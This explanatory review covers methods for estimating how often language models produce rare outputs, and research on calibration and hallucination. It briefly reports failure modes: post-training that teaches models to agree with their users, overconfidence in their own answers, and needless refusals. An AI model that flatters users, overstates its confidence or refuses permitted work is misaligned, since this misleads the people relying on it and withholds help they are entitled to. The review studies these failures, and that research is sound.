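In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of the problem: how often three small Transformers, with one, two and four layers, would each output a particular token when given random input. The models always output their highest-scoring token, so all the randomness comes from the input. A token with a probability of 0.1% after every input would therefore never appear.

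Wu and Hilton used eight kinds of input, such as hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and English words. They drew each token independently, so the inputs have realistic token frequencies but make no sense.

They found each token's true chance of being output by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per kind, with chances between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 inputs, too few to expect even one occurrence of the most common target.

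### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common, and then corrects for the change:

chance = average over draws from q of [p(x) / q(x)] × (1 if the output occurs, otherwise 0)

Here p(x) is the original probability of input x and q(x) is its probability under the new distribution. Suppose a model outputs the target whenever the input contains a certain word, which happens in one input in 10 million. A researcher draws 1,000 inputs from a distribution where half contain the word, and sees the target about 500 times. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.0000002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0000002 / 1,000, or 1 in 10 million, which matches the true rate.

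The method is unreliable if the new distribution doesn't cover every way the output can arise. If a second, equally rare word also triggers the output, the true chance is 2 in 10 million, but a researcher who doesn't know about that word will nearly always get an estimate of about half that. The estimate is still right on average, but only because the second word will very occasionally turn up and make it about 10,000 times too high.

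Wu and Hilton tried two ways of finding a good distribution. The first calculates how much each token at each position tends to raise the target's score and makes helpful tokens more likely, treating each position independently. The second takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs where the target scores highly. The random walk can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

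### Extrapolating from activations

Importance sampling needs to find inputs that produce the output, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a particular result is infeasible, but the chance of that result is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

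An alternative method, activation extrapolation, records the model's activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach values that produce the target output. The main version splits the activations just before the output layer into two parts: the component along a single direction that strongly affects the target's score, and the remainder. It treats the two parts as independent and pairs the component from each sample with the remainder from every sample, which turns about 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

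Suppose the model outputs the target only when both parts have unusual values, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000. Among 65,536 samples, about 6.6 have an unusual first part and 6.6 an unusual second part. Pairing every first part with every second part therefore gives about 43 combinations that produce the target out of 4.3 billion, or 1 in 100 million. This estimate is correct if the parts are independent. If unusual values tend to occur together, the true chance could be thousands of times higher.

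A simpler version fits a normal distribution to the difference between the target's score and the highest score, and estimates the probability of the target output from the distribution's tail.

### Which methods did best

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

In this formula, p is the true chance and q is the estimate. The loss depends only on their ratio, so a tenfold error in a given direction produces the same loss whether p is 1 in a billion or 1 in 100,000. The loss is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate.

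| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and the random walk had the clearest advantage on the largest model. The estimates were still rough. A method would score 1.48 if it underestimated every probability by a factor of 3.8, or overestimated every one by a factor of 11.

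The scores also overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Several methods often returned an estimate of zero, which has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve that replaced the zeros with small positive numbers. They fitted the curve using the true probabilities of other target tokens, which someone using these methods wouldn't have.

The recombination method improved only up to a point when given many more samples, and it still performed worse than importance sampling. This suggests that its independence assumption limited its performance. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did the work, still considers activation methods more promising because they don't depend on finding an input that triggers the output.

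### A score that allows estimates of zero

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that needs no such adjustment:

loss = p^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = q

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets the relative cost of underestimates and overestimates. With ε close to zero, tenfold errors cost the following:

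| α | Tenfold overestimate | Tenfold underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 40.5 |

Setting α to 2 and ε to 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of 1.5 for neutral comparisons and 3 to 6 when checking for catastrophic failures, where missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm.

The loss for an estimate of zero depends on ε, which the evaluator chooses. With α at 1.5 and the ε that Parulekar and Liu used, estimating zero when the true probability is 1 in 10 million gives a loss of about 330, over a hundred times the loss for a tenfold error. If a method often returns zero, its average loss therefore mostly reflects how often it does so.

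### Multiplying conditional probabilities

Parulekar and Liu also introduce a new estimation method, an adaptation of multilevel splitting, which breaks one very small probability into a product of larger ones:

P(level k) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(level k given level k − 1)

The levels are values of the target's margin, meaning its score minus the highest score of any other token. The margin is usually negative, and the model outputs the target when it rises above zero. The method has four steps:

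1. Start with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and set the first level so that 40% of them are above it.
2. Discard the rest and copy the remaining ones until there are 2,000 again.
3. Move each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it back below the level, so that the copies spread out.
4. Set the next level in the same way, and repeat until a level reaches zero.

If 17 levels each keep 40% of the samples and 58% of the last group reach zero, the estimate is 0.4¹⁷ × 0.58, or about 1 in 10 million, even though no single step requires measuring an event rarer than 40%.

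The random steps need a formula for how likely any set of activations is, including sets far from those seen on real inputs. Parulekar and Liu use a distribution with heavier tails than the normal distribution. In a check on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal input, 8% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low with this distribution, compared with 92% with a normal distribution. Like the recombination method, splitting therefore extrapolates from an assumption about the tail. The steps may also reach activations that no real input would produce.

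### The ranking depends on the penalty

Parulekar and Liu tested the methods on the same models and kinds of input as Wu and Hilton. The table shows average losses for the unadjusted estimates.

| Method | α = 1.5: 1, 2 and 4 layers | α = 2: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,500 |
| Recombined activations | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,000, 860 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 225, 443, 707 | 84,000, 338,000, 538,000 |
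| Importance sampling, random walk | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, splitting did best on two models and roughly tied with recombination on the third. With a larger penalty for underestimates, recombination did best on all three because it tends to overestimate.

Importance sampling fell from first place to last, mainly because its estimates were often zero and were not replaced. Parulekar and Liu also improved the recombination method's results by correcting an error in its public code. The change in ranking shows how much Wu and Hilton's adjustment had helped importance sampling, but it does not mean that importance sampling is always worse.

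The true chances of the rarest tokens are uncertain. A token with a 1 in a billion chance appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured chance is typically off by about half. When Parulekar and Liu left out tokens with few occurrences, splitting no longer consistently beat recombination at α = 1.5. Splitting's advantage was clearest for chances of roughly 1 to 5 in 100 million, where it had a lower loss on every model. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long per token as recombination.

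### The tail of replies to one query

The methods above vary the input and fix the output rule. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the chance that a model's randomly sampled reply to one fixed query has some unwanted property, as judged by another model.

Importance sampling can estimate how often a model's replies have a rare property. A modified version of the model, more likely to produce the property, writes the replies. Each reply with the property gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. This weight is the product of the ratios for each token, so it can become extreme. If each of 100 tokens is 10% more likely under the modified model, the reply's weight is 1/1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 14,000. A few replies with large weights can then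 dominate the estimate.

Angell and colleagues limit this by keeping the modified model close to the original. They either mix the two models' token probabilities or switch to the original model after the first few tokens. If they switch after ten tokens, only those ten affect the weight, which would be about 1 in 2.6 in the same example.

Importance sampling matched plain counts from 10,000 replies per query while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The paper reports that 500 replies are enough to estimate chances of around 1 in 10,000.

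The comparison is reasonably convincing for chances of 1 in 1,000 or more, but not for much smaller ones. Ten occurrences in 10,000 replies give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and smaller counts are even less precise. Angell and colleagues also left out queries whose count was zero. A query with a true chance of 1 in 100,000 would enter the comparison only if the property occurred at least once, and the rate estimated from its count would then be at least ten times too high. Some of their estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion, and 10,000 replies are too few to check them.

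### A method that samples only the original model

Liu and colleagues adapt multilevel splitting's idea of copying promising cases, so they don't need the modified model. The original model writes many replies at once and pauses at intervals. The method groups the unfinished replies by their internal activations, and later by how strongly they already show the property. It then gives each group the same number of copies and keeps the group's total weight unchanged.

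Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished replies look promising. Together they have 1% of the total weight. The method divides this among 500 copies, so each copy gets 0.002%. If 50 of these copies end up with the property and no other replies do, the estimate is 50 × 0.002%, or 0.1%. A poor choice of groups makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

Liu and colleagues compared this method with Angell's on a small story-writing model, over 40 runs of 14,336 replies each. Counting the rare output in about a million replies gave it a chance of 1.24 in 100,000.

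| Method | Average estimate (per 100,000) | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.72 |
| Liu and colleagues, most accurate version | 1.25 | 2.07 |
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.94 |

In this test, Angell's method was noisier than plain sampling, while the new method had about half the variance of plain sampling. But the new method's standard deviation was still larger than the chance it was estimating, so a single run could easily be off by a factor of two. The averages are weak evidence of accuracy because the reference is based on only 13 occurrences. On Llama-3.1-8B, where the reference chances were between 0.25% and 3.8%, the new method's errors were 14% to 26%, and Angell's were 31% to 129%.

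### The choice of inputs

An estimate of how likely a rare output is for one query is a poor guide to how likely it is for others. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a query could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. Estimating how many times the output will occur in a day therefore also requires knowing what people will ask.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare outputs by multiplying conditional probabilities over increasingly extreme behaviour, such as longer and longer replies. The method requires only the model's replies. To make the probability well defined, they generate random prompts from the token representations of a second model. The estimates varied substantially with the choice of second model, and the researchers warn against treating them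 as rates in actual use.

A fixed set of inputs is still useful for comparing models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used importance sampling over inputs to compare models that were all more than 99.9% accurate, and found that their estimated failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolated from a small set of queries to a much larger one, but assumed that both sets contained the same kinds of query. If users start asking different questions, an output with an estimated chance of one in a billion could become much more common even if the model doesn't change.

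## What a model's confidence says about whether it is right

How often a model will produce a statement does not settle whether the statement is true. Aboulalaâ points out that no term in the training objective refers to the world. A model gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" because that is what people write. When people repeat a misconception, a model that predicts text well will give it a high probability too.

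### One answer in several wordings

The probability of a reply also depends on how many ways there are to word it. Suppose someone asks which city hosted a trade fair, and the right answer is Lyon.

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Lyon" | 20% |
| "It was Lyon" | 20% |
| "The fair took place in Lyon" | 20% |
| "Nice" | 30% |
| Anything else | 10% |

The model names Lyon, the correct answer, 60% of the time, even though its most probable single reply is wrong. Length also lowers a reply's probability, so even a correct sentence made of likely tokens can be very improbable as a whole.

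Nakkiran and colleagues, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore measure a model's confidence in the meaning of an answer. They ask the model the same question 50 times at a temperature of 1 and group the replies by meaning. For mathematics, a program extracts the final answers and compares them. For other questions, a second language model extracts the answers and identifies equivalent ones. Semantic confidence is the share of replies in the largest group, about 60% in the example. A model is semantically calibrated if its most frequent answer is right on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%.

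### When the theory predicts calibration

The theory applies the loss argument to whole answers. If a model has a semantic confidence of 70% on some set of questions but is right on only 60% of them, moving probability away from its most probable answer would lower its log loss. But the model writes one token at a time, so it has to start correcting for this before the answer appears.

Suppose the first token of the reply is "Lyon" with a probability of 50%, "It" with 40% and "Nice" with 10%, and half the replies that begin with "It" go on to name Lyon. The semantic confidence in Lyon is then 70%. To bring it down to 60%, the model has to multiply the probability of every reply naming Lyon by 0.64 and then rescale. For the first token, this means multiplying by

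factor = 1 − 0.36 × (share of replies beginning with this token that name Lyon)

The factor is 0.64 for "Lyon", 0.82 for "It" and 1 for "Nice". After rescaling, the three tokens have probabilities of 43%, 44% and 13%. To get the factor for "It" right, the model must be able to estimate how replies beginning with "It" will end.

Nakkiran and colleagues predict semantic calibration for models trained on log loss that can easily predict the distribution of their own answers before they start writing. This condition doesn't require a model to predict which answer is correct. It probably holds for a question about a capital city, but not for a many-step mathematics problem, where the answer emerges only at the end.

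### Direct answers and step-by-step reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the prediction in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematical questions and two sets of factual ones, and prompted the models for a bare answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics, step-by-step reasoning. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and their calibration error had no visible relation to their accuracy.

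The results for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct, a set of mostly competition-level problems, are typical of the contrast. The figures are calibration errors in percentage points, measured with a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model | Base, bare answer | Base, sentence | Base, step by step | Post-trained, sentence | Post-trained, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
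| Qwen3-4B | 1.8 | 1.7 | 23.0 | 49.0 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 | 3.1 | 20.3 | 50.7 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.0 | 2.4 | 20.2 | 50.4 | 15.4 |

Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. On easier school problems, their most frequent answer was almost always right, but its lead over other answers was often modest. If 60% of a model's replies agree on an answer and such answers are right 98% of the time, the model is underconfident by 38 percentage points.

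The post-trained models were mostly overconfident. A model that gives the same answer every time has a confidence of 100%, so its calibration error equals its error rate, and anything that makes it more accurate also reduces its calibration error. The smaller calibration errors in the last column therefore don't necessarily mean that reasoning made these models better at estimating whether their answers are right.

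Comparing three models with a common origin gives better evidence about the cause. A Mistral base model and a version trained further on example answers, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than a version trained on preferences. In another test, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small additions to five base models to predict the models' own distributions of answers. Calibration was good where the additions learned this easily and poor where they did not, mainly in step-by-step reasoning. This supports the proposed mechanism, although the test covered only one family of models and one set of questions.

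### Overconfidence in its own answers

The chat format, which marks each message as the user's or the model's, makes post-trained models somewhat more overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They ran the post-trained versions with both a plain prompt and the chat format. The table shows ECE in percentage points for three of the models, calculated over all four options.

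| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Across all six models, post-training added 13.1 points on average and the chat format added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with post-training and another 1.1 with the chat format.

They then asked the post-trained models how confident they were in a given answer, and changed only who appeared to have given it. The models were more confident when the answer was in their own message than when it was in the user's. The average difference was 16 points when the researchers used the probability of the token "true" as the measure of confidence, 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". Moving the answer into the user's message reduced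 ECE by 10, 18 and 26 points respectively.

This remedy needs no retraining, but the test is biased in its favour. The researchers asked about each of the four options separately, and three are always wrong, so almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence will improve the score. Even a model that always stated 25% would have an ECE of zero. The results are good evidence that models favour their own answers, but weaker evidence that the remedy helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

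### Obscure questions inside a good average

A model's confidence can score well over a whole set of questions and still be badly wrong for one group of them. Suppose a model is 90% confident in every answer.

| Questions | Share of all questions | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 90% | 92% |
| Obscure | 5% | 90% | 52% |
| All | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence is 38 points too high on the obscure questions. It makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 questions, 240 of them on the 500 obscure ones. Someone who asks mostly about obscure subjects would get wrong answers almost half the time.

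According to Nakkiran and colleagues, a model should be calibrated on each of two groups of questions if it can easily predict its own answers and tell which group a question belongs to. But if one group is very rare, correcting the model's confidence on it would barely lower the average log loss, so training may leave the error in place.

Base models were also well calibrated on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models, so they don't keep the same high confidence on every question. But a hard question may concern a well-known subject, and the average over SimpleQA could hide a group of questions on which the models are badly calibrated. A direct test would group questions by how often their subject appears in the training text and measure calibration in each group.

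### False answers and facts seen once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a calibrated base model must produce false statements when some facts are too obscure to appear in its training text. Their main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could use to infer the ones missing from that text. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

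Suppose 20% of the birthday statements that people write are about someone who doesn't appear in the training text. A model cannot tell the true dates in these statements from false ones, so it can give a high probability only to the other 80%. If it is calibrated, it gives those statements a total probability of 80%, because that is how often they occur. The remaining 20% must go to statements with low individual probabilities. Each person has one true birthday and 364 possible false ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to false statements.

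The share of singletons in the training text estimates how much is missing from it. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements concern people who appear only once, the chance that the next statement concerns someone new is about 20%. The full result is

error rate ≥ singleton share − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ is the miscalibration, measured as the difference between the total probability the model gives its high-probability answers and how often those answers occur. With a singleton share of 20%, 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, a calibrated model must be wrong at least 19% of the time. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum is about 8%.

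The theorem doesn't imply that models get singletons wrong. A model could memorise every birthday it read, including those it read once, and still have roughly the minimum error rate because it guesses the ones it never read. The singleton share is measured over statements rather than people, so if 20 people appear once and 80 appear ten times each, singletons make up 20 of 820 statements, or 2.4%.

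### What the argument assumes

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that users' questions have the same distribution as the training examples. They expect real models to do worse where these assumptions fail. Their assumption that facts are arbitrary, with every possible answer equally likely, is more contestable, because a reader can work out many facts they have never seen, such as the sum of 3,412 and 5.

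An earlier version of the theory, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), similarly assumes that whole statements are all equally likely to be true if they are unseen. *Innovation* (2026) separates two of the theory's consequences: a calibrated model must sometimes make false statements, and it makes them about as often as new facts would appear in further text. The simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) agree with the predicted link between singletons and false statements.

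Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, reject the assumption of equal likelihood for science, where known results make some untested ideas more plausible than others. Under the original assumptions, a model would have almost no chance of stating a new truth. They add a group of plausible candidates, each with a probability of being true between α and β, and show that

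α/(1 − α) ≤ true new statements / false new statements ≤ β/(1 − β)

where both counts cover only the plausible candidates. If each has a 10% chance of being true, a model can expect one discovery for every nine false statements.

They tested the idea by training models on chemical formulas and DNA sequences while varying the share of singletons. The models had to produce formulas and sequences that scientists reported only after the models' knowledge cutoff. A higher share of singletons led to more correct discoveries in both fields and both model families, and differences in the variety of the training data did not explain the effect. The share of singletons therefore indicates how much remains unseen, including truths as well as falsehoods. This doesn't help a model guess birthdays, because no date is more plausible than another.

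The argument also applies only to base models. A post-trained model can avoid false answers by saying "I don't know", which makes it miscalibrated as a predictor of text but more useful. A system that looked up a fixed list of answers and declined every other question would never state a falsehood. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists causes of hallucination unrelated to singletons, including post-training that teaches models to agree with their users.

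### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues think post-trained models keep guessing partly because tests reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such a rule, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

They propose stating a confidence target t in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The model in the earlier example would gain 0.20 points per familiar question and lose 3.80 per obscure one, for an average of zero. It could average 0.19 by declining the obscure questions. But it is 90% confident in every answer, so it can't use its confidence to choose which questions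 to decline.

### When the correct output is unlikely text

A model can also fail when the question contains all the information it needs. Suppose someone asks it to restore a smudged word. The visible letters favour "cassowary" over "cat" by 50 to 1, but "cat" is 1,000 times as common in that context. Combining the two gives odds of 20 to 1 for "cat". Guessing "cat" is the best bet over many such smudged words, but it is wrong whenever the word was "cassowary". We should therefore expect models that rely heavily on what is typical to make more errors when the correct output is improbable.

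Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can reduce this reliance by making the evidence explicit. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, first spelled out the word, which made "1" the natural continuation, and it counted correctly.

They conclude that R1 is the better model for this task, assuming the two had similar training data. The model receives the word in pieces such as "EEP" rather than letter by letter, which is one difficulty its reasoning overcomes. The example therefore shows that intermediate steps can overcome a weakness in the direct answer, but it doesn't show how much reasoning helps with improbable outputs in general. A test of that would keep the task the same and vary only how probable the correct output is.

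### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Another approach is to train a model to estimate how likely it is to be right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this with ten open-weight models in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*. Before answering multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, each model predicted its accuracy, meaning the probability it would give to the correct option.

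Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on new topics. Part of the gain may come from a change in how confidence was measured, since the researchers read the trained models' predictions from their internal activations instead of asking for a number.

Yax and colleagues then examined what the models had learned to predict. They compared accuracy with consistency, which measures how concentrated the answers are:

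consistency = 1 − (entropy of the answers / largest possible entropy)

Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always chooses the same one. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 97% and each of the other three 1%, its consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy is 1%, so it would be overconfident if it reported its consistency as its confidence.

On medical topics absent from the training questions, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model gave high confidence to many questions where it consistently chose a wrong answer. On arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test was much closer to the training questions, since its difficulty lay between levels the model was trained on.

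The predictions of models trained on arithmetic still matched accuracy on other arithmetic questions, but on science and medicine questions they matched consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training questions, the more closely the predictions matched consistency rather than accuracy. The models also learned to match consistency earlier in training.

Plausibly, a model's consistency can be estimated for any question, but estimating its accuracy requires having seen how it performs on similar questions. The study covers fairly small models that answered without reasoning, so larger models might generalise better. But a confident wrong answer may look the same inside the model as a correct one, in which case training on other subjects would do little to help detect it.

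Semantic confidence has the same weakness. It also measures how much a model's answers agree, so it cannot show which frequent answers are wrong.

### Should every benchmark report calibration?

In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that developers and benchmark designers should report calibration alongside accuracy. Two models may both score 90%, but one may be equally confident in its right and wrong answers while the other is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. OpenAI published calibration curves for GPT-4, but Hu and colleagues found that none of the later major releases they examined explicitly evaluated calibration.

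More accurate models are not always better calibrated. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 was nearly twice as accurate as a model with 3 billion parameters, but the small model scored higher on a calibration measure on two of three question sets. Hu and colleagues also argue that better models won't necessarily become calibrated, citing a finding by Cao and colleagues that scale barely improves entropy calibration. This evidence is less direct because entropy calibration concerns text the model itself generates. The gap also shrank considerably on code.

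Another objection is that users often prefer direct answers to hedged ones. Hu and colleagues reply that a system can use its confidence without displaying it, for example to decide when to search for a source or ask a person to review the answer. This is convincing, since the designer still needs a reliable measure of confidence even if the user never sees it.

Hu and colleagues also make the wider claim that false answers, repetitive writing and needless refusals are all forms of miscalibration, though they accept that no single remedy would fix them all. Critics could reasonably reply that these problems have different causes and need different remedies. The case for reporting calibration doesn't depend on this claim. But one ECE figure per benchmark would have missed the obscure questions in the example above, so each figure would need a breakdown by topic.

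### Using confidence in practice

A model that is well calibrated on average can still be poorly calibrated on rare topics, so anyone who relies on it for those topics should check its calibration on them separately. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that models give more false answers about rare medical conditions, but this doesn't show that calibration is worse there, because a model could make more errors and lower its confidence to match.

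Checking a model's confidence against its accuracy takes few questions if the gap is large. With 100 obscure questions and a true accuracy of 52%, the measured accuracy is typically within 5 points of the true value, which is easily precise enough to show that a confidence of 90% is too high. But a random test of 1,000 questions contains only about one from a topic that makes up 0.1% of use, so evaluators have to collect questions on that topic deliberately.

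Evaluators should also recalibrate on questions from the intended use. If they mark a sample of answers and those with a stated confidence of 90% are right 70% of the time, they can report 70% for such answers from then on. Yax and colleagues provide indirect support for choosing similar questions. They trained models to predict accuracy, and the resulting confidence followed accuracy only on questions close to the training data, but they did not compare ways of correcting existing confidence figures. A single correction for all questions would also leave the 90% in the earlier example unchanged, because that figure is already right on average.

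A low token probability is a reason to check an answer, especially when the token determines the fact being stated. In "She was born on 7 March", a probability of 2% for "7" is more worrying than 2% for "She", which may only mean that the reply could have begun differently. If asking the question several more times changes the wording but not the date, the low probability came from the wording. Base models have good semantic calibration, which supports using agreement between answers in this way, but post-trained models often repeat an answer more consistently than their accuracy justifies. Important answers from post-trained models should therefore be checked against an outside source, even when every token has a high probability.
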